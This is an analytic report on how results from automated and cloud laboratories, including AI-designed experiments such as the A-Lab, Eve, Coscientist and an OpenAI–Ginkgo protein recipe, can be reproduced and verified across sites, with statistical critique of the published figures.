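With six replicates per recipe at each site, the difference between the two sites' gains has a standard deviation of about 0.14. The gap of 0.10 in the first row could therefore easily be due to chance. A gap as large as the 0.38 in the last row would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the average of 23% may not describe either laboratory.

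The pass in the first row depends heavily on the assumed 0.08. If the team knew nothing about site variation beyond its own two results, the 90% interval would run from about −1% to 87%, and the verdict would be undecided. A team without good earlier data should add sites before adding replicates.

### Failures and how they show

| Step | Possible failure | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | The developer used a weak control | The new recipe beats the developer's control but not the best established recipe |
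| 2. Instructions | The software filled in a missing setting differently at each site | The two lists of resolved settings don't match |
| 3. Screening | The operator replaced an ingredient for safety reasons | The approved instructions have a different hash from the submitted ones |
| 4. Materials | The extract thawed during shipping | The temperature recorder shows a peak, and both recipes yield little at that site |
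| 5. Calibration | The reader is near its maximum | The purified samples differ by less than 0.34 |
| 5. Blind controls | The robot dispensed unevenly across the plate | The two hidden sets of the control recipe disagree |
| 6. Sites | The recipe depends on one laboratory's equipment | The gain is large at one site and absent at the other, although the controls worked at both |
| 7. Data | Someone left out failed wells | The file has fewer results than the plate had wells |
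| 8. Decision | The team moved the pass mark after seeing the results | The report differs from the dated plan |

Finding the cause of a failure is often harder than the table suggests. Arias and Taylor lost valuable samples to software faults and operators' mistakes. Often neither they nor the company's staff could diagnose a problem, and they had to repeat experiments many times, hoping to learn whether the science or the laboratory was at fault. They also lacked the small checks that researchers make without thinking at the bench, such as noticing that a pipette has drawn up too little liquid. Their experience was with one company, before the spring of 2024, and the technology may have improved since. The outside team should still keep enough material and money for a second round, and it should not announce on the basis of one bad plate that an AI system's recipe has failed.

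### Experiments that do not fit

Some experiments need an operation that the laboratory doesn't offer. Arias and Taylor assumed that Emerald could run a very common method of separating DNA with their own choice of buffer, but the instrument did not allow it. Emerald also had no fluorescence or atomic force microscopes, so they needed materials shipped back for imaging. They might have improvised in their own laboratory, but a cloud laboratory's customers can use only what its software supports. Emerald had only one suitable instrument for some procedures, which limited how many replicates a team could run in a given time.

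Sample preparation can be the obstacle even when a cloud laboratory offers the main measurement. Drug Discovery & Development argues that without remote control over preparation, a cloud laboratory is in effect an ordinary contract laboratory, where staff carry out the customer's request in their own way. A test there can still be useful, but the code no longer describes the whole experiment.

Living samples are also difficult to ship. The cell-free extract can travel frozen, but some cells and tissues change or die on the way, and cells that survive may behave differently for days. If an AI system's claim concerns fresh tissue from a patient, a distant laboratory might measure the effects of the journey as well as the treatment. It is usually better to send the instructions to a laboratory near the source of the samples.

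Hazardous work needs restricted facilities with trained staff, suitable containment and legal permission. An outside team that wants to check a claim about a dangerous pathogen or an explosive therefore has to find an authorised laboratory willing to run the experiment, and may not be allowed to publish the instructions that a third team would need. The software also may not detect the danger. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the risk from a centrifuge depends on what is in the tubes and whether someone has sealed the rotor, but the instrument's ordinary commands include neither fact.

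## What automated laboratories have shown about reproducing results

In *Cross-laboratory validation of machine learning models for copper nanocluster synthesis*, Montoya-Gonzalez, González-Huerta and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI model's predictions would hold in two cloud laboratories. They trained models to predict which mixtures of chemicals would form copper nanoclusters, particles of up to about a hundred atoms. They ran the training experiments remotely at Emerald Cloud Lab in Austin, Texas, then repeated part of the work at Carnegie Mellon University's automated laboratory in Pittsburgh, which they operated through Emerald's software.

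### Copper nanoclusters in two cities

In each experiment, a robot mixed copper sulphate with a detergent-like chemical, cooled the mixture for an hour and added ascorbic acid (vitamin C). A spectrometer then heated the mixture to 45 °C and, every 43 seconds, measured how much light it absorbed. The models had to predict the ratio of the mixture's absorbances at two ultraviolet wavelengths after 40 minutes. A ratio near one meant that nanoclusters had formed, and a ratio near zero meant that they had not.

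The team trained seven kinds of model on 40 mixtures made in Austin and tested them on six others. A simple linear model had a typical error of 0.131, compared with 0.308 for always guessing the average. When the team made the same six mixtures in Pittsburgh, the linear model's error rose to 0.227. The model explained about 82% of the variation in the ratios in Austin and, if the true ratios varied as much in Pittsburgh, about 46% there.

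Six mixtures are too few to show whether the model is less accurate in Pittsburgh or works just as well there. If the errors at the two sites were independent, a model equally accurate at both would still show a difference this large about one time in five.

The chemistry seems to have transferred better than the predictions. A mixture that formed nanoclusters in Austin also formed them in Pittsburgh, with the absorbance peak in the same place. The strength of the absorbance was less consistent. It varied by 10% to 20% between four batches of successful mixtures in Austin, whereas Montoya-Gonzalez and colleagues reported the variation in the Pittsburgh comparison only as "below 50%". They suggest that the stock solutions had aged, especially the ascorbic acid.

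A change that affects both wavelengths equally cancels out of the ratio, so weaker absorbance alone would not explain the larger prediction error. Old ascorbic acid might also have slowed the reaction, leaving the mixtures at a different stage after 40 minutes. The team could test this by preparing fresh solutions at both sites and putting the same reference mixture on every plate.

The paper's abstract overstates the result when it claims that the method "eliminated both operator and instrument-specific variability". Both sites used the same models of pipetting robot and spectrometer, so the study could not show what happens with different equipment. The same team also ran the experiments at both sites, which makes this a repetition in a second laboratory and not yet a reproduction.

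An outside team could take the next step, because the data, code and experimental protocol are public. It might not need all 40 training mixtures. A computer had spread 20 of them evenly over the possible recipes, and the best model trained on only those had an error of 0.073, compared with 0.214 for the best model trained on the 20 that the researchers had chosen by hand. The 0.073 is probably too low, since it is the lowest error among several models tested on the same six mixtures. Three replicates each of the 20 computer-selected mixtures and the six test mixtures would fill 78 wells of a 96-well plate.

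The outside team would also find two slips in the paper, neither of which affects the main result. The conclusion mentions six pipetting robots, but the methods section lists five serial numbers. The neural network's R², a measure of how much variation a model explains, is printed as 0.200, but by the paper's own formula it should be about −0.20, because the network did worse than guessing the average.

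Zhu and colleagues describe a larger network of automated laboratories, in Toronto, Vancouver, Glasgow, Illinois and Fukuoka, that worked on a single search for organic laser materials. Together, the sites made and tested more than 1,000 candidates and picked out 21 top performers. This is good evidence that distant laboratories can contribute to one search, but much weaker evidence that two of them would measure the same value for the same molecule. To find that out, every site would have to measure the same few molecules without knowing the others' results.

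### A robot that retested the cancer literature

*Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot* (Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues, 2022) used automation to check other people's results, whereas the nanocluster team checked its own. The robot, Eve, was built for early-stage drug discovery and can choose its own experiments, but in this study it tested claims that the researchers supplied.

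Text-mining software extracted about 35,925 statements from 12,260 papers on breast cancer, each saying that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene. Researchers selected 74 statements that were medically interesting and involved drugs that were easy to buy. Eve, an automated laboratory system, treated two standard lines of breast cancer cells with each drug and measured the activity of the corresponding gene. Two teams ran closely related versions of the experiment months apart in the same laboratory.

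The study classed 43 of the 74 statements as "repeatable" and 22 as "reproducible" or "robust". A statement counted as repeatable if one team found a statistically significant change in one cell line. With two teams and two cell lines, each statement had up to four chances to pass at the 5% level, so up to about 14 of the 74 could have passed even if none of the drugs had any effect.

The change also did not have to go in the direction the original paper reported. For 13 of the 43 statements, the published table of results shows a change in the opposite direction to the one human readers found in the paper. For example, according to the literature, resveratrol, a plant compound, raises the activity of the gene PTEN, but Eve found that resveratrol lowered it in both cell lines. The figure of 43 is therefore the number of statements for which Eve detected an effect, and only the figure of 22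 measures agreement with the literature.

That second figure is made up of three groups:

| Group | Original cells | Cells in which Eve confirmed the statement | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducible | One of the two lines | The same line | 6 |
| Minor robustness | The line called MCF7 | The other line | 4 |
| Major robustness | Neither line | Either line | 12 |

The 22 cases concern 21 different statements, because one statement, that the drug SAHA lowers the activity of the gene CCND1, is in both of the first two groups. The results matched these 21 statements and went the opposite way for 13 others. If the directions were pure chance, a split at least this favourable would occur about 11% of the time. This calculation is rough, and some of the opposite results came from different cells than the original ones, so they don't necessarily contradict the papers. Still, the study is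 weaker evidence for the literature than "43 of 74" makes it seem.

It is not strong evidence against the literature either. Roper and colleagues list several reasons why a true statement could fail, such as cell lines that have changed over the years or differences in method. There were also few replicates. A two-sided sign test counts only how many replicates went up and how many went down, so with six replicates it is significant only if all six agree. This may be why only two of the 43 statements reached significance for both teams in the same cell line.

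The software also misread some papers. One of those two statements was about the drug etoposide and the gene p53, but the original paper described a variant form of the gene. Eve found a clear effect, but it had not tested the paper's claim. People who checked the 43 repeatable statements against the papers found four that the papers did not make.

Eve's tests were replications as this report uses the term, because Eve tested each claim with its own standard experiment instead of the original method. This also makes the tests cheap. Roper and colleagues estimate that Eve's successors could test all the extracted statements in five years for about $10 million, or $278 each. A project that repeated cancer experiments by hand cost $52,574 per paper. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the manual project repeated each paper's main results and corresponded with the authors. The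 $278 is also a forecast by the people who built the robot, and the first 74 statements took them about 18 months.

Such a robot would make a sensible first filter. It could test thousands of simple claims and pass the surprising failures to people, who would start by checking that the software had read the paper correctly.

### The A-Lab dispute

Misreading the data caused more trouble for the A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that makes inorganic powders. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 "novel compounds" out of 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%.

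The A-Lab worked through each target as follows:

1. Researchers chose a compound that computer calculations predicted to be stable or nearly so.
2. Models trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients and a temperature.
3. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and ground up the product.
4. An instrument passed X-rays through the powder and recorded the pattern of peaks. Software compared this pattern with those of known and predicted crystals to identify what the powder contained.
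5. If the target made up half of the product or less, another algorithm proposed a new recipe.

Everything depended on the fourth step, because the software's reading of the peaks decided whether an attempt had succeeded.

Chemists at Princeton University and University College London re-examined the results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They discussed 43 products, the original 41 and two more that the A-Lab's researchers had obtained by regrinding and reheating failed samples by hand, and concluded that none was a new material. In their view, most were misidentified. A few were correctly identified, but other researchers had already reported them.

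Leeman and colleagues' most common objection concerned disorder. In an ordered crystal containing two metals, each metal has its own fixed positions, while in a disordered one the two are mixed at random over the same positions. The database behind the A-Lab's predictions contains only ordered structures, so a well-known disordered material can appear in it as an undiscovered ordered one. Leeman and colleagues thought that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials.

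Ordering the two metals in a compound may add peaks to its X-ray pattern, but if the metals have similar numbers of electrons, the ordered and disordered versions can look almost the same. Leeman and colleagues also argued that in other cases a known compound, or a mixture of several, explained the peaks better than the target did. Anyone who claims a new material has to rule out such explanations as well as show that the new structure fits. Leeman and colleagues judged that automated analysis of these patterns was not yet reliable.

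In *Author Correction*, the A-Lab researchers Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied that their claims of novelty had been "subject to misinterpretation" and that they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also reanalysed the X-ray patterns for the 40 remaining successes by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. The journal's reviewers checked this work.

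The journal now carries the paper under a different title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, and the numbers have changed:

| | As first published | As corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%) |
| Inconclusive | None | 4 |
| Not made | 17 | 17 |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |
| A disordered version of the target | Not mentioned as a success | Counts as a success |

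The 36 of 57 in Zhu and colleagues' 2026 paper is therefore the corrected figure, although they still describe the materials as "novel". One online copy of the corrected paper still has the old figure, 41 of 58, in a summary line.

The last row of the table explains much of the remaining difference between the two sides. If the A-Lab made a known disordered version of a target, Leeman and colleagues would say that it discovered nothing, while the corrected paper would count a successful synthesis, and both can be right. The two sides still disagree about cases where the critics think known compounds explain the peaks, because Szymanski and colleagues report that in all 36 cases they could fit the pattern well only by including the target.

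The correction is a larger concession than its wording implies, because the 2023 paper stated that 52 of the 58 targets had, as far as the researchers knew, never been made before. That meant they were new to science, not only to a prediction platform. But *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "retracted", which goes further than the correction does. The claim that a robot can make most of a list of predicted compounds, usually alongside some by-products, has survived in a weaker form.

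### When interpretation is the weak point

A second automated laboratory would probably not have caught the A-Lab's errors if it had used the same analysis software. It would have made the same powders, recorded similar peaks and misidentified the powders in the same way. The matching results would have looked like a successful reproduction. Similarly, two teams can get the same inflated score on a coding test if both run it in containers that include the answers.

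The critics made their case from the published X-ray data without repeating any of the syntheses. This re-scoring depended more on expertise in crystallography than on robots. Reanalysis can't resolve the four inconclusive compounds, however, because their patterns fit both the target and other known substances, and the measurements didn't capture the information needed to tell them apart.

Automation could help with those four. The A-Lab makes several grams of each powder, so it could send part of a sample to an outside laboratory for a different kind of measurement. That laboratory could measure which elements each part of the powder contains, although the results are harder to interpret for a mixture. A robot could also heat the samples for longer than the A-Lab's standard four hours to get a purer product, which would make both measurements clearer.

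Speed makes the problem worse if checking doesn't keep up. The A-Lab tried about 21 recipes a day, but a crystallographer may need much longer to rule out every plausible alternative for one pattern than the laboratory took to try one recipe, so unchecked results could pile up each day it ran. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, who wrote a roadmap for autonomous laboratories, consider this the field's main limitation. They think verifying a candidate discovery is now harder than producing one.

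To check its reported successes, a laboratory should choose a random sample of them and have outside experts interpret the raw data without seeing the software's conclusions. If Leeman and colleagues are right that the disorder problem affected two thirds of the A-Lab's 41 successes, experts checking ten of them would very likely have noticed it before publication.

### AI systems that run experiments

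The A-Lab combined specialised algorithms. Coscientist, which its developers presented in 2023, was built on a general language model, OpenAI's GPT-4. According to Zhu and colleagues, it designed, planned and carried out palladium-catalysed cross-coupling reactions, a standard way of joining two carbon-based molecules. It searched the internet, read the instruments' manuals and wrote the code to control them. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, likewise presents it as a combination of language models, search, code and laboratory automation. (King also helped to write the study with Eve.)

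It is unclear whether an independent team has repeated Coscientist's experiments. Making the same molecules again would be a poor test of the AI system, because chemists already knew that cross-coupling works. The interesting claim is that Coscientist could plan the reactions and operate the equipment by itself. To reproduce that, a second team would need the original version of GPT-4, the prompts, the harness, and copies of the web pages and manuals that Coscientist read, because a changed manual could lead it to write different code.

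A replication would be more practical. The second team could give a current model the same goals but different instruments, run each task perhaps 20 times, and count how often the product was correct. Success would support the general claim that language models can do this kind of work, though failure would prove little.

OpenAI's cell-free protein experiments with Ginkgo Bioworks in 2026 produced a recipe. This result is easier to check because anyone who has the recipe can try it without access to GPT-5, the model that designed it.

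The 40% fall in cost per gram and the 27% rise in protein per litre need separate checks. If both figures describe the same recipe, and the cost covers only the ingredients, then the ingredients for a litre of reaction cost 0.60 × 1.27, or about 76%, of the earlier amount. In that case, the saving came partly from cheaper ingredients and partly from a higher yield. A second laboratory could measure the yield directly, but it would need the same price list to confirm the cost. If it paid more for one ingredient, it might get the same yield but a smaller saving.

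It is also unclear whether anyone independent has repeated this result. An outside check would be useful because OpenAI sells access to the model and Ginkgo sells time in the laboratory. The check could compare the new recipe with the best established one as a control, using fresh ingredients at a site that Ginkgo doesn't run. Testing only two recipes would cost far less than the original search.

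A successful check would confirm the recipe but would not show how much GPT-5 contributed. Measuring that would require comparing GPT-5 with a simpler search method given the same number of experiments. As of July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues knew of no verified case in which an AI agent had made a genuinely new discovery and confirmed it experimentally without human help.

### A result that robots cannot check

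Some studies of AI in the laboratory measure how it affects people's work. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial with 153 novices that tested how AI help affected their practical laboratory work. A novice may contaminate a sample, misjudge a volume or fail to notice that something has gone wrong, and the question is whether advice from an AI model prevents such mistakes. A cloud laboratory can't repeat this trial, because its robots would do the work instead of the novices.

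Robots could still follow the trial's written procedures exactly, to show that a careful worker would succeed and that failures were not due to bad instructions or materials. They could also measure all the participants' samples in the same way, without any information about who had received AI help.

The rest of a replication needs new participants, who cost much more than additional wells on a plate. With two equal groups and a success rate of about half, a trial of 153 people could reliably detect only differences of about 23 percentage points or more. Detecting a difference half that size would take about four times as many participants. Models also improve between trials, so a second trial with a newer model would test a different claim, and one with the old model might have to take place before the developer withdrew it.

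### Who can use these laboratories

An outside team that wants to repeat a chemical or biological result has to find a laboratory that will take the work. Commercial operators are the most direct option, but Ginkgo's $39 protein test doesn't accept new reaction recipes, and Emerald's academic price in 2022 was about $24,000 a month. At that price, a team that needed three months to learn the system and run its experiments would pay about $72,000, more than the manual cancer project spent per paper. A cloud laboratory is therefore better value for a team checking many results than for one checking a single claim.

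University laboratories may be cheaper for researchers with connections there. The nanocluster team thanked Emerald and Carnegie Mellon's administration for access to the two sites, and one of its leaders is a professor at Carnegie Mellon. The team's experience doesn't show what researchers without such connections would pay, or whether Carnegie Mellon would have given them access.

The largest public effort is a network of programmable cloud laboratories funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). In 2026, NSF announced $380 million for 20 teams over four years. The Astera Institute, a philanthropy, is adding more than $20 million for shared data standards, open data, reproducibility and faster publication. The laboratories cover fields from biotechnology and chemistry to metals and electronics.

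The programme has grown a lot since NSF's *Test Bed* (2025), the call for proposals, which planned four to six awards and a total of $100 million. Only organisations with existing facilities could apply. The call set out what NSF expected of each laboratory, or "node":

- The node gives outsiders remote access through open interfaces and lets them run experiments of their own design.
- It holds workshops to recruit new users, including from smaller colleges, and then trains them. Companies can use the network too.
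- It works with the other nodes on common protocols and on standards for data and for checking instruments.
- It proposes pilot projects that test how reliable and reproducible automated methods are.
- It takes measures against misuse and plans how to keep running after the award ends.

These terms are good for somebody who wants to check a published result, but they come from the call, not from the text of the 20 awards. A node could also run a pilot project on whether its own methods are reproducible without giving outsiders instrument time to retest somebody else's claim. Under the call, nodes are to recruit users around chosen scientific problems, and a team that doubts a rival's claim about a molecule may not fit any of them.

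In its announcement, NSF describes remote access as something still to come and doesn't name a node that is already open. A team planning a test now should ask individual nodes when they will accept outside users, what they will charge and whether they will let users publish unfavourable results.

The evidence so far most lacks comparisons between many sites, which the network could provide. Every few months, several nodes with suitable equipment could each make the same reference mixture, such as the copper nanocluster mixture that worked in both Austin and Pittsburgh, and publish all the measurements. After a year or two, outside teams would know roughly how much results vary between laboratories and could use that estimate, instead of an assumption, to decide how many sites a test needs.
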